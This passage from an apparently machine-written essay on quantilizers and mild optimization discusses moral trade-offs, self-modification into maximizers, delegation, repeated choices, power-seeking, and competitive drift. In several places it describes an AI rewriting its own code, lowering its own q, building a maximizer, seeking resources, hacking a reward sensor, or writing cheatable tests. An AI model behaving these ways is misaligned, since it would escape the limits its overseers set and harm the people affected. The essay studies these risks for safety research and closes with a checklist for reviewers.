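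The usual excuse is that a standard of rightness, which determines which acts are right, differs from a decision procedure, which is a way of choosing what to do. A utilitarian doctor may believe the right treatment is always the one with the best consequences, yet follow a standard protocol because improvising would lead to more mistakes. Similarly, designers can believe the best allocation is the one with the most welfare and still build a quantilizer because they expect a maximizer to do worse in practice.

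On this reply, the designers are still maximizing when they choose q, so they do not need Slote's theory and Bradley's objection does not affect them. But they cannot use the distinction to dismiss the loss. If ending factory farming was the best plan, their standard still implies that keeping the farms was wrong, even if building the quantilizer was reasonable. They would also have to lower q when they had good evidence that the objective had become more accurate, while someone who accepts Slote's view could leave q unchanged as long as the results were good enough.

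### Who bears the loss

In the worked allocation, only insects are worse off under a 0.01-quantilizer than under a maximizer. Their welfare falls from 10 units to 0.55, while people's rises from 0 to 0.945. People gain about a tenth of what insects lose, so total welfare is about 8.5 units lower.

On what Bostrom calls a person-affecting view, our obligations are mainly to those who exist now or will come to exist, and the absence of a happy being harms nobody. Most of these insects would exist only with the extra resources, so forgoing billions of them would matter very little on this view. People alive today could still lose a lot if a limited system failed to find a treatment for ageing that a less limited one would have found. Bostrom notes that someone with this view has to balance safety against speed, because a breakthrough cannot help people who die before it arrives.

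The farm animal case is harder to dismiss. If only one human plan in a thousand would end factory farming, a 0.1-quantilizer will almost certainly leave it in place. Most of the animals affected have not been born yet, and which individuals are born depends on the plan. Bostrom points out that, on a person-affecting view, we have no general reason to influence which future people exist. Applied strictly to chickens that live for only a few weeks, this reasoning would excuse nearly everything that happens on farms after the next few months. Many people who see no duty to create happy animals would still object to creating miserable ones.

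Wild insects could lose even more if they are sentient and their lives are as bad, in proportion to their moral weight, as human lives are good. If their total moral weight is 1,250 times humanity's, relieving 1 percent of their suffering would be worth 12.5 units, more than the whole improvement at stake in the worked allocation. A quantilizer would hardly ever attempt this, because hardly any human planner would.

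None of these animals has a say in the limit. The planners who supply the base distribution and the designers who choose q are all human, and humans keep 94.5 percent of the resources in the worked allocation.

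## Whether the limit survives delegation, self-modification and repeated choices

In the worked allocation, a quantilizer makes one choice from a fixed list of plans. A system that managed land for years would make thousands of choices, and some of its options would change how it made later choices. Even with no rival systems, it could rewrite its own code, build another AI to do the work, or reach an extreme allocation in small steps.

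### How a satisficer can turn into a maximizer

Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that turning itself into a maximizer is an easy way for a satisficer to reach its threshold of expected utility. The argument starts from an inequality:

E[U | a maximizer of U exists] ≥ E[U | a satisficer of U exists].

A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer in the same position sometimes makes a worse one. (Armstrong allows an exception for worlds in which others punish maximizers.) So if a satisficer has a strategy that meets its threshold, a maximizer carrying out that strategy will meet it too. Rewriting itself as a maximizer is the easier way for the satisficer to meet its threshold if the strategy is complicated and the rewrite is simple.

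Suppose an AI has to reach a total welfare of 5.5. It might spend years working on habitats, breeding and food supply, or it might change one line of its own code from "take any plan above 5.5" to "take the best plan". The modified system would then give insects everything and produce a welfare of 10, which also passes the threshold.

Some readers of the post objected that a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to change. Armstrong replied that an agent that could stay above its threshold forever without changing would never get anything done. In the cases that matter, the agent still has to act, and becoming a maximizer is one of the actions that would meet its threshold.

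Another reader gave a case where a satisficer can meet its target only by becoming a maximizer. A satisficer on a game show needs an expected 9 paperclips. If it loses a coin toss, it gets 8. If it wins, the host offers it 9, which it can refuse to get 10 instead. The satisficer would accept the 9, so its expected prize before the toss is only 8.5. If it rewrote itself as a maximizer, it would hold out for the 10, which would raise the expected prize to 9. A satisficer that chose its whole strategy in advance would not need the rewrite, because it would plan from the start to refuse the 9, but it would then be behaving like a maximizer.

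Forbidding the system to edit its own code does not solve the problem, because it can build a separate maximizer. It could also build something that spreads without being a maximizer. One commenter's example is a machine that makes paperclips and copies of itself. A breed of happy insect released into the wild could spread similarly. Another approach is to require the agent to keep its expected utility above the threshold at all future times. Armstrong points out that the agent could do this by blinding itself or switching itself off once it had passed the threshold, since no new information could then lower its expected utility.

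According to Arbital, satisficing is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. It is consistent because a satisficer that examines its own way of deciding finds it acceptable. A reflectively stable agent would not choose to replace its way of deciding with a different one, but a satisficer might, because it also finds many other methods acceptable, including maximizing.

The line between using a tool and building an optimizer is also blurred, so designers can't simply ban everything that optimizes. Arbital's example is a thermostat, which pushes one part of the world towards a particular temperature. A land-management system will install many such devices, and software that chooses planting dates or delivery routes is only somewhat more of an optimizer than a thermostat is.

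### Why a quantilizer would rarely build a maximizer

When MIRI announced quantilizers in 2015, it answered this objection by arguing that maximizing is often a good way to satisfice but not necessarily to quantilize. If handing decisions to a maximizer is very unlikely under the base distribution, a quantilizer will avoid doing so even when it would raise expected utility.

The 1/q limit provides the protection. If a human planner would hand the allocation to a maximizer with probability d, the quantilizer does so with probability at most d/q. It reaches that limit in the worked allocation, because a maximizer would produce a welfare of 10, which puts the plan to build one at the top of the ranking. If one planner in a million would build a maximizer, a 0.1-quantilizer does so one time in 100,000.

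Strictly speaking, a quantilizer is not reflectively stable either. It will sometimes replace itself with a maximizer, though rarely if d is small. Arbital therefore describes quantilizing as incremental progress and treats stability as the main unsolved part of mild optimization.

AI developers now routinely build powerful optimizers, training systems by rewarding whatever behaviour scores highest, though in 2015 it was reasonable to think of this as bizarre. If a base distribution described what AI developers would do with a land-use problem, "train a system to get the best score" would be among the most ordinary plans in it. If one in a hundred developers would do this, a 0.1-quantilizer would build the maximizer 10 percent of the time, and a 0.01-quantilizer would always build it.

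Designers could draw the base distribution from farmers and conservation planners instead. This would help only while those people made little use of strong AI. The training data of a model trained on recent human text also includes a great deal about machine learning. Designers could delete plans that delegate to an optimizer, but they would have to recognize such plans. "Hire a contractor to improve yields" may be one if the contractor uses a powerful AI.

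#### Milder successors

Arbital suggests that a mild optimizer could be allowed to build another system if the new one is at least as mild. The condition would also have to cover any optimizing process that arose as an unintended side effect. Two quantilizers with the same q are not always equally mild. If a 0.1-quantilizer builds a second 0.1-quantilizer that uses the first one's choices as its base distribution, the second selects from the best tenth of the best tenth, or the best hundredth, so the pair works as a 0.01-quantilizer.

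Developers could weaken the limit by accident if they retrained their planning model on plans that the quantilizer had selected. After six rounds at q = 0.1, the system would pick from the top millionth of the original human plans, even though q was still 0.1 in each round. To prevent this, developers would have to use the original base distribution for each new version.

A quantilizer that can change its own q has a similar problem. Suppose one planner in ten would cut q tenfold if asked to review it. Smaller values of q produce more welfare by the objective's measure, so the cut ranks first, and a 0.1-quantilizer always makes it. With q at 0.01, the system is then certain to make any top-ranked change that one planner in a hundred would make. Each cut makes another more likely, so q has to be set where the system cannot change it.

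### How many bits it takes to ask for a maximizer

One critic argues that quantilizers are just a disguised form of the older idea of letting a perfect optimizer communicate with the world through a very narrow channel. On this argument, a q-quantilizer performs about as well as a perfect optimizer whose strategy must fit into log₂(1/q) bits, give or take a constant. The value of log₂(1/q) is about 3.3 bits at q = 0.1, 6.6 bits at q = 0.01 and 20 bits at q = 10⁻⁶.

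A quantilizer can match an optimizer limited to n bits. About 2ⁿ strategies fit into n bits. If the base distribution gives each of them the same probability, the best has a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ, and a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ always picks it. An optimizer with slightly more than n bits can also do as well as the quantilizer. In a long numbered list of strategies drawn at random from the base distribution, about one in every 2ⁿ belongs to the top fraction 2⁻ⁿ, so the first of these probably appears somewhere near position 2ⁿ. The optimizer can specify that strategy using about n bits for its position and a few more for the instruction to use the list.

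The critic concludes that quantilizers fail, since researchers at MIRI had already decided that narrow channels were an unsatisfactory way to control a powerful AI. The right short message can do a lot of damage, and an instruction to build a maximizer might be quite short.

The phrase has 17 characters, counting spaces. Predictable English carries roughly one bit per character, so a good compression scheme might encode the phrase in about 17 bits. If the base distribution matched this encoding, the phrase would have a probability of 2⁻¹⁷, or about one in 131,000. A 0.01-quantilizer applies only 6.6 bits of selection, so it would choose the phrase about one time in 1,300. At q = 10⁻⁶, the quantilizer would choose the phrase every time.

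Seventeen bits are enough to specify a plan to build a maximizer only if someone or something else can supply the details. With no existing computers or outside help, the plan would have to include the design of the computer and the program, which might take billions of bits. If capable AI agents are available to do the work, one sentence could be enough. A quantilizer has to specify less as the tools around it improve, so the same q may become less safe over the years.

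The equivalence is weaker at the values of q that designers would probably use, because it holds only up to a constant number of bits, and a constant of 20 or 50 is much larger than the 6.6 bits in question. It also depends on the encoding. If plans that people often choose get short codes, a plan with base probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, and the bits argument gives the same d/q limit as before. Building a maximizer takes 20 bits if one planner in a million would do it and 6.6 bits if one in a hundred would.

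The objection is therefore strongest against a base distribution that favours plans with short descriptions. A distribution based on human behaviour instead favours plans that are common among people, and designers can investigate whether those plans include building a maximizer.

### Many small choices

MIRI's announcement mentions that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. This happens because the 1/q limit applies to each choice separately. Over n choices, a particular sequence can become up to (1/q)ⁿ times as likely as it was among the planners. For ten choices at q = 0.1, this is a factor of 10¹⁰.

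Suppose insects start with none of the budget, and human planners review it once a year for ten years. Each year the planners have a 10 percent chance of giving insects another tenth of the budget, and otherwise they change nothing. After ten years, insects have a tenth of the budget on average, and the chance that they have all of it is one in ten billion. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses separately each year gives them another tenth every time, because that is the higher-ranked option and has a probability of exactly 0.1. After ten years insects are certain to have the whole budget, although each decision was at most ten times as likely as it would have been with human planners.

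Repetition is less of a problem when the harms add up. If each choice does a separate hidden harm, and no choice affects the options or hidden harms of later ones, the quantilizer's expected total harm is still at most 1/q times the planners'. The factor of 10¹⁰ matters when the harm comes from the combination of choices. For example, giving insects another tenth of the land may be harmless the first nine times but catastrophic the tenth time.

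#### Choosing a whole policy at once

The simplest repair is to quantilize over complete policies, which specify an action for every situation over the whole period. The 1/q limit then applies to the entire sequence. In the ten-year example, a 0.1-quantilizer would pick from the best tenth of the planners' ten-year histories. Insects would get about 28 percent of the budget on average, with a one-in-a-billion chance of getting all of it.

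The limit on the whole sequence holds only if the system keeps to the policy it has drawn. If it draws a new one every year and follows only the first step, it is making ten separate choices again.

Whole-policy quantilization also gains much less than quantilizing each decision separately. Suppose the system makes n independent decisions of equal importance, and the values of the options in each are normally distributed. Choosing separately at q = 0.1 improves each decision by 1.75 standard deviations. Choosing a whole policy at q = 0.1 improves the total by 1.75 standard deviations of the total, which averages 1.75/√n of a single decision's standard deviation per decision. This is 0.175 with 100 decisions and 0.0175 with 10,000, so the system would do little better than the planners it copied.

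#### Limiting how often the system reaches each state

Vanessa Kosoy's quantilal control limits where the agent ends up instead of which sequence of actions it takes. It applies to a Markov decision process, a standard model in which the world is always in one of a list of states, and the current state and action determine the probabilities for the next one. An imagined adversary attaches a hidden penalty to each state. The penalties can be as large as the adversary likes, as long as the base policy would incur an average of no more than 1. The agent then looks for the policy with the best worst case, which means making

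average reward − η × (the largest ratio of the agent's time in a state to the base policy's time there)

as large as possible. Here η is a number that sets how seriously to take the hidden penalties, and time in the near future counts for more than time in the distant future.

This handles the ten-year example, because the world in which insects own everything is itself a state. If the planners would spend a billionth of their time in that state, an agent with a ratio of 10 spends at most a hundred-millionth of its time there, no matter how small the steps leading there are.

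Kosoy's *Computing an exact quantilal policy* shows how to find the best policy efficiently:

1. Treat the share of time that the agent spends in each state taking each action as an unknown.
2. Require these shares to add up to 1 and to be consistent with how the world moves between states. Set them to zero in any state that the base policy never reaches.
3. For each remaining state, calculate the average reward minus η times the ratio for that state. The guaranteed value is the smallest of these results.
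4. Choose the shares that make this guaranteed value as large as possible.
5. Convert the shares back into a policy. In each state, the probability of an action is its part of the time spent in that state.

These steps form a linear program, which computers can solve in time polynomial in its size. But the size includes the number of states, and a realistic model of a country's farmland has far too many to list. The method also assumes that the designers know how the world moves between states. If a harm depends on how the world reached a state, the state has to include that history.

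The strength of the limit also depends on the size of the rewards. The agent accepts a higher ratio whenever the extra reward exceeds η times the increase in the ratio. In the budget model, total welfare can rise by at most 9, so with η = 1 the ratio never exceeds 10. If yayflies raise the possible gain to about 10,000, the ratio could reach about 10,000 too. Designers who want protection that does not depend on the insects' advantage should fix the largest permitted ratio directly.

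#### Plans that share one mistake

Choosing at random among many high-scoring policies does not help if they all score highly for the same wrong reason. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* studies agents in worlds where some states are corrupt, meaning the observed reward differs from the true reward. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward. If there are many routes into and out of the shower, most of the high-scoring policies may pass through it, and a random choice among them would then usually still put the robot in the shower.

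The paper's remedy is to choose among policies that get their reward from different states. The agent first calculates how much reward each policy gets from each state. It then finds non-overlapping groups of states, each of which can give some policy at least a chosen level of reward. Finally, it picks a state at random from all the groups combined and follows the policy matched to that state's group. If the chosen level is 0.9 out of 1 and one of the 100 states in these groups is corrupt, the average true reward is at least 0.9 × 0.99, or 0.891.

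In simpler worlds, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and high true rewards are common. If at most 0.1 percent of states in such a world are corrupt, an agent using the best reward level earns an average reward within about 0.06 of the best possible. The paper describes the general version as unsuitable for practical use, because the agent would have to evaluate an enormous number of policies.

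The experiments used a small grid with one corrupt square, which showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, and one, two or four good squares worth 0.9 each. With four good squares, a standard learning agent earned a true reward of only 0.009 because it spent nearly all its time on the corrupt square. The quantilizing agents earned between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on their reward level. With one good square, they earned between 0.05 and 0.38, and the level the theory recommends earned the least. Choosing between the good square and the corrupt one with equal probability would have earned 0.45, so the implemented agent did well below what the theoretical one would have done.

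This method could protect a welfare-maximizing system against a faulty sensor in one insect farm. It would not prevent numerical swamping, because it selects states by their scores rather than using human plans as a base distribution. In the budget model, every allocation that scores at least 80 percent of the maximum gives insects at least 78 percent of the resources, so choosing among these allocations at random leaves people with at most 22 percent.

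#### Quantilizing the choice of quantilizer

Demski's recursive quantilization is meant to improve the base distribution and the objective as well as the plans. In *Recursive Quantilizers II*, the system selects among question-answering programs that can also propose a safe distribution of programs or a way of scoring them. People supply the first distribution and scoring rule. After quantilizing with these, the system draws two of the resulting programs, takes a new scoring rule from one and a new safe distribution from the other, and quantilizes again. It repeats this, with no program ever scoring itself, until another round would change nothing.

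This is attractive for an impartial welfare objective because nobody knows the right moral weights at the start. Later rounds could correct the first guesses, including those about what people meant by their feedback. But the post gives two reasons to doubt that quantilizers are the right starting point.

One problem is that each round can multiply the risk of catastrophe by 1/q. If the first distribution has a risk of one in a million and q is 0.1, the limit on the risk rises to one in 100,000 after one round, and after six rounds there is no limit. Demski's possible answer is that better programs are also better at spotting catastrophes, which could reduce the risk from round to round. If each round's risk were half the previous round's, the total over any number of rounds would be less than twice the first round's risk. Demski does not yet see how to show that the risk would fall fast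 enough.

Random errors can also build up. A poor scoring rule in one round selects poor programs, which then propose worse scoring rules. Suppose each round is equally likely to double or halve the moral weight assigned to an insect. After 16 rounds, a typical error is a factor of 16. If insects yield 10 times as much welfare as people, the system might estimate that they yield 160 times as much or only 0.6 times as much, and the second error reverses the ranking of plans.

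A follow-up comment on the post suggests starting from one trusted program and sampling only close variations of it. Each new program would also have to be better in several respects, such as accuracy and the safety of its reasoning, and the process would stop when it could find no such program. Defining "close" is hard, because a program that differed from the trusted one only in its answer to "can insects suffer?" would be very close by most measures, but changing that single answer can have enormous consequences later.

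### Ten thousand choices, or ten thousand copies

Small risks add up even when the choices have nothing to do with one another. If each choice has a one in 10,000 chance of a drastic plan, the chance of at least one in 10,000 choices is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent.

If this is a 0.1-quantilizer working at its limit, human planners making the same 10,000 choices would have had a cumulative risk of about 9.5 percent. That risk is also high, but people rarely make so many decisions so quickly.

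To keep the total risk at 1 percent over 10,000 choices, each choice may carry a risk of only one in a million. At q = 0.1, the probability of drawing a drastic plan from the base distribution can then be at most one in ten million. To confirm that by inspection, designers would have to examine about 30 million plans without finding a drastic one.

A hundred copies of the system that make a hundred choices each have the same total risk as one system that makes 10,000. The problem of combined harms also applies to copies. Ten copies that each control a tenth of the world's farmland could together make an outcome 10¹⁰ times as likely as it would be with human planners, even if none of them knew that the others existed.

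The risk of a worldwide disaster depends on whether copies draw their random numbers independently. Suppose ten regions face the same decision, and each copy has a 1 percent chance of choosing a drastic plan. With independent draws, there is a 9.6 percent chance that at least one region suffers and practically no chance that all ten do. If every copy uses the same random number, there is a 1 percent chance that all ten regions suffer at once. Designers who care most about avoiding a worldwide disaster should prefer independent draws, even though local disasters would be more frequent.

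### Whether mild optimizers seek resources

AI safety researchers worry that many kinds of AI would try to gain control of resources, because resources help with almost any goal. MIRI suggested that quantilizers would be less likely to do this if the base distribution gave seizing resources a low probability. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves a result that seems to conflict with this suggestion. The result covers maximizers, satisficers, quantilizers and even agents that minimize utility.

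The running example is the video game Pac-Man. The player can go left and die at once, or go right and reach either a cherry or an apple. An agent can assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes in six ways. The table shows how many of these assignments make survival more likely than death.

| Decision rule | Survival more likely | Death more likely | Equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
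| Maximizer, or quantilizer with q = 1/3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Satisficer with a threshold of 3, or quantilizer with q = 2/3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Random choice, or quantilizer with q = 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Under every rule, at least twice as many cases favour survival as favour death, because survival leads to two outcomes and death to one. More generally, suppose a larger set of options contains n copies of a smaller set. A copy is a part of the larger set that can be obtained from the smaller set by swapping the labels of some outcomes, without changing the full list of options. Then, for any utility function, at least n times as many of the ways to reassign its utilities among outcomes make the agent more likely to choose from the larger set as make it more likely to choose from the smaller one. Options that preserve the agent's power usually lead to more outcomes, so they tend to form the larger set.

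The theorem assumes finitely many options and, for quantilizers, a uniform base distribution, in which every option has the same probability. A quantilizer based on human behaviour does not have a uniform base distribution. If planners would hardly ever seize a neighbour's land, the 1/q limit keeps such plans rare, however many outcomes the extra land would make possible. The theorem still shows that limiting how hard a system optimizes is not enough without a suitable base distribution.

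Turner and Tadepalli also count utility functions without considering which ones designers are likely to choose, so no prediction about a single fixed objective follows from their theorem. An impartial welfare objective, however, would rank plans to gain resources near the top. A plan that doubles the budget and then divides it as the average planner would has a total welfare of 2.18. A plan within the original budget would have to give insects 13 percent to score as highly, and only about one planner in a million would do that. The quantilizer will therefore choose plans to acquire more land, money or energy up to 1/q times as often as people would. People often try to increase their budgets by ordinary means, so designers should expect a welfare quantilizer to do so constantly.

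### What a reviewer should ask to see

A reviewer who has to approve such a system should ask its designers for the following evidence:

1. An estimate of how often the base distribution hands decisions to a stronger optimizer, made recently, with the actual model and prompt. Divided by q, it should be below the risk that the designers have agreed to accept. The estimate should cover hiring, buying and training as well as writing code.
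2. A written rule for which tools count as optimizers, with examples close to the line, such as yield-prediction software and outside contractors with their own AI.
3. Proof that the system cannot change q, the base distribution, the ranking or its own code, and a record of every change that people make to them.
4. The history of the base distribution. If any of its training data came from plans that an earlier version selected, the designers should report the combined q for all the rounds.
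5. A statement of what the limit applies to, whether that is one action, one year's plan or a complete policy. If the system chooses complete policies, the designers should show that it does not draw a new one partway through.
6. The number of choices that all copies together will make before the next review, and the total risk over that number.
7. An explanation of how the copies generate random numbers, and a test for outcomes that no single copy could produce but several could produce together.
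8. The fraction of plans in the base distribution that increase the system's own budget or powers, and a limit on both that people enforce from outside.
9. Results from simulations as long as the intended period of use, in which the system has realistic opportunities to delegate, to acquire resources and to approach an extreme allocation in small steps.

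## Whether mild optimizers would survive competition

A quantilizer could stay within its limit and still have little effect on how the world divides its resources. Its developer might lower q to keep up with other companies. Systems that optimize harder might grow faster and take over most of the work, and their behaviour might enter the quantilizer's base distribution. Reducing one of these pressures can leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

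### What a developer gains by lowering q

Suppose a developer earns b × ln(1/q) from harder optimization, so each tenfold cut in q adds about 2.3b. Welfare in the worked allocation rises in roughly this way, by about 0.2 units per tenfold cut. But if human planners would choose a drastic plan with probability ε, a quantilizer may choose it with probability ε/q. Let L be the harm such a plan does to the world, and let the developer bear a share s of it. The developer's expected profit is then

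b × ln(1/q) − s × L × ε/q,

which is highest at

q = sLε/b.

The table uses ε = 10⁻⁴ and L = 1,000b.

| Developer's share of the harm | q the developer chooses | Chance of a drastic plan | Income from optimization | Expected harm to the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1 | 0.1% | 2.3b | b |
| 10% | 0.01 | 1% | 4.6b | 10b |
| 1% | 0.001 | 10% | 6.9b | 100b |

A developer who bears only a tenth of the harm accepts ten times as much risk as one who bears all of it. This raises the developer's income by 2.3b but raises expected harm by 9b, most of which falls on other people.

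Small values of s are realistic. El and Zou (2025) point out in *Moloch's Bargain* that the public typically bears the harm from AI's social hazards, and that the organizations that deploy the systems may be held responsible only if a court finds them liable. Larger damages would raise s, but a company cannot pay out more than it is worth, so no company could compensate people for an allocation that left them with nothing.

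A better base distribution benefits the public only if someone other than the developer fixes q. At the developer's preferred q, the chance of a drastic plan is b/(sL), which does not depend on ε. If careful vetting makes drastic plans ten times rarer in the base distribution, the developer cuts q tenfold and the risk stays the same.

Competition can also eliminate the developer's gain. Suppose two developers serve the same customers, and the one with the smaller q takes income from the other equal to b times the logarithm of the ratio of the larger q to the smaller. Each developer bears a tenth of the harm that either system does, and ε and L are as before. The table shows one developer's expected profit.

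| | Rival keeps q at 0.1 | Rival cuts q to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep q at 0.1 | −0.2b | −3.4b |
| Cut q to 0.01 | +1.2b | −2.0b |

Cutting q leaves a developer 1.4b better off whatever the rival does, so both developers cut it. Each then loses 2b instead of 0.2b, and neither gains a customer. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the same term for AI companies' reluctance to slow down alone.

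#### Google DeepMind's judgement

At least one leading developer, Google DeepMind, has said publicly that it does not expect mild optimizers to add enough safety to justify the performance they lose. Its April 2025 safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, discusses satisficers and quantilizers under the heading of limited optimization, and predicts that they would perform significantly worse because they restrict an agent's planning and execution uniformly.

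The plan gives no measurement to support this forecast. It adds that developers had not tested most designs of this kind in frontier systems and that only experiments could show whether they can be made competitive. The forecast is still plausible, because a 0.1-quantilizer gives up most of the available improvement in many of the earlier examples.

The plan's objection is to a uniform restriction, so a selective one might be a smaller competitive disadvantage. Suppose a land-management system makes 10,000 decisions a year, and only 100 of them could move more than 1 percent of the budget. Quantilizing only those 100 would leave 99 percent of its decisions unrestricted. The developer would also have to track the combined effect of smaller decisions, since the system could otherwise reach an extreme allocation in steps of 0.9 percent.

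The plan presents limiting how far ahead a system optimizes as more promising. In myopic training, the system learns only from results within a short horizon. When a coding agent writes its own tests, a single reward for the tests and the code can teach it to write tests that are easy to cheat. Under myopic training with approval feedback, an overseer rates the tests by how useful they look, and the agent isn't rewarded for making its later work easier. Experiments cited in the plan found that this prevented some multi-step cheating by language-model agents.

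Approval feedback would bring human opinion into an impartial welfare objective, much as a base distribution of human plans does. Overseers would give low ratings to plans that leave people with nothing if they dislike such plans, and to plans that help insects if they care little about insects. Simple versions of myopic training also make a system worse at long-term planning, which would be a serious handicap in managing land or an economy.

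### When harder optimizers grow faster

Even if most developers chose q responsibly, the other developers' systems could become dominant by growing faster. Dan Hendrycks argued more generally in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that if AI systems differ, developers copy the successful ones, and some kinds spread faster than others, then the traits that help a system spread will become common even if nobody wants them to.

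Suppose maximizers start with 1 percent of all the resources that AI systems manage, and their holdings grow 5 percentage points faster per period than those of mild optimizers, compounding continuously. After t periods, the ratio of maximizers' resources to mild optimizers' resources is

e^(0.05t)/99.

The two groups are equal when t = ln(99)/0.05, or after about 92 periods. By period 184, maximizers have 99 percent.

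| Maximizers' starting share | Growth advantage per period | Periods until they have half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 points | 92 |
| One in a million | 5 points | 276 |
| 1% | 1 point | 460 |
| 1% | 0.05 points | 9,190 |

Reducing the maximizers' starting share by a factor of 10,000 only triples the time, while reducing their growth advantage by a factor of 100 makes it a hundred times longer. An agreement that almost everyone keeps may therefore be less useful than one that reduces the advantage of breaking it.

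Differences in saving could produce a growth gap of 5 percentage points. If resources earn 5 percent per period, a maximizer that reinvests everything grows that much faster than a mild system that spends all its returns on beings alive now. An AI that gave future welfare the same weight as present welfare might reinvest for a very long time before breeding any extra insects.

Maximizers could also grow faster because they find better plans. Suppose plan quality follows a normal distribution, each standard deviation adds 1 percentage point of growth, and the maximizer can find plans in the top trillionth. Starting from a 1 percent share, maximizers would catch up with 0.1-quantilizers in about 85 periods and with 10⁻⁶-quantilizers in about 207. Lowering q therefore delays maximizers from catching up but doesn't prevent it, and it makes the quantilizers more dangerous in the meantime.

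However, a falling share of resources does not always make people worse off. If mild systems can keep what they already own, people could be as well off in period 92 as at the start, even while maximizers take most of the newly available resources. People become worse off when a faster-growing system can seize their land, outbid them for it or change the rules that protect it.

#### Races that everyone would like to stop

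Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) considers competition in space, where colonists may burn much of what they reach to get further ahead. In a July 2025 talk on whether good values can survive competition, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses this as an example of a race that leaves every party worse off than an available alternative. Coordination is a possible solution to such races, because all the parties would prefer to go more slowly.

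An insect-welfare maximizer could join such an agreement. Suppose a contest between it and a group of mild systems would destroy 30 percent of the resources and leave each side with half of the rest. Each side could then expect 35 percent of the original total, so both would do better under a binding agreement that gave the maximizer 45 percent and the mild systems 55 percent.

Carlsmith thinks the harder case is a rival whose values themselves give it an advantage. He imagines "locusts" that want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. They might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent sooner. Nobody could persuade them to compromise by promising less waste, since they value consuming resources.

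The damage locusts could do depends on whether others can defend what they hold. One reader of the talk put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at perhaps 80 percent, and concluded that leaving locusts alone would lose only about 20 percent of the future's expected value. Carlsmith is less confident about space warfare, and thinks the best futures would probably require considerable restrictions on competition. But he warns that the power to impose those restrictions could lead to tyranny or stagnation.

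#### Good values may cost very little

Carl Shulman has argued that spreading through space with good values would take only slightly more resources than just spreading. An agent that wants happy worlds can use the same ships as one that wants only to expand, and can put off using most of its resources until the expansion is over.

In the growth model, a system that spends 1 percent of its 5 percent return on the people alive now and reinvests the rest grows at 4.95 percent. A maximizer that reinvests everything has an advantage of only 0.05 points and needs 9,190 periods to go from 1 percent of total resources to half. If total resources grow and the number of people does not, keeping people comfortable takes a smaller and smaller share of income.

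Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) discusses a related argument, which starts with humans controlling 99 percent of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controlling 1 percent. Jessica Taylor had suggested dividing the humans into 99 groups. If each group gains influence as effectively as the AI, then by symmetry each should end up with as much influence as the AI, and humans should keep 99 percent in expectation. The assumption is that for any strategy the AI could use, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence.

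Both arguments can work for an agent that is mild only in its ends. Such an agent could gather resources as effectively as any maximizer and then use a quantilizer to divide them between people and insects. It can copy every move its rivals make until that last step. But because it maximizes while gathering resources, edge instantiation reappears at that stage. For example, it might use extreme methods to take land from people before dividing the land moderately.

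An agent that is mild in its means cannot copy its rivals so freely. If human planners would rarely use the winning strategy, the 1/q limit keeps it rare for a quantilizer too. Taylor's symmetry then no longer holds, because 99 groups of quantilizers do not gain influence as effectively as one unrestricted AI. Shulman's argument fails for the same reason when the fastest way to spread is one people would rarely use.

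Wei Dai raised a similar problem in the comments on *The strategy-stealing assumption*. An AI that respects its user's mistakes will do worse than one that applies superhuman planning to what the user really wants, especially if unaligned AIs can exploit those mistakes. For example, the user might not understand a rival's subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano replied that the AI he had in mind would know everything the unaligned AIs knew about which resources were useful, and would acquire them while keeping the user in control. A quantilizer may know just as much, but its base distribution limits how far it can act on that knowledge.

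Mild optimization is much less of a handicap when the winning strategy is common among human planners. They often reinvest profits or buy better machinery, so a quantilizer can do the same. It is at the greatest disadvantage when the winning strategy is fraud, land seizure or something entirely new. Laws that make fraud and seizure unprofitable therefore help mild optimizers survive and also protect people directly, though lawmakers would struggle to anticipate new strategies.

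### When the base distribution follows the competition

A developer can make a quantilizer more competitive without changing q by training its planning model on what successful competitors do. The quantilizer will then pick from the best tenth of a more aggressive set of plans.

Retraining on selected plans can compound the selection, as happens when a quantilizer learns from its own past choices. In a market, the data may come from many companies' systems, and no single developer may notice. Suppose all those systems are quantilizers with the same q, and drastic plans rank highest. Let w be the share of new training data that comes from their choices, with the rest coming from people who would choose a drastic plan with probability ε₀. The base probability in the next generation is then

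ε_next = (1 − w) × ε₀ + w × ε/q.

Each generation multiplies the old probability by w/q and adds a little from the human data. The drift therefore levels off only if w is smaller than q. At q = 10 percent and w = 5 percent, the base probability settles at 1.9 times the human level. At w = 20 percent, the probability roughly doubles each generation. Starting from one in a million, it passes 10 percent after 16 generations, and from then on the quantilizer always chooses a drastic plan.

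A smaller q puts a stricter limit on w. At q = 0.01, selected plans can make up at most 1 percent of the data, which would be hard to guarantee for a model trained on text from a world where AI systems make many of the decisions.

Maximizers in the market speed up the drift. Suppose they always choose drastic plans, and 20 percent of the data reflects what all systems in use are doing. When maximizers have 1 percent of the market, the base probability of a drastic plan is at least 0.2 percent, and a 0.1-quantilizer chooses one at least 2 percent of the time. When they have half the market, the base probability is at least 10 percent, and the quantilizer always chooses a drastic plan. In the earlier growth example, maximizers reach half the market after 92 periods, and by then the surviving quantilizers would behave like maximizers too.

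Researchers call the general effect performativity. *Take Goodhart Seriously* describes it as a feedback loop in which a model changes the world that supplies its data. A recommendation system, for example, changes what its users like and then learns from their new habits. The effect grows with the system's power to change its surroundings, and it can occur within a single training run or between versions.

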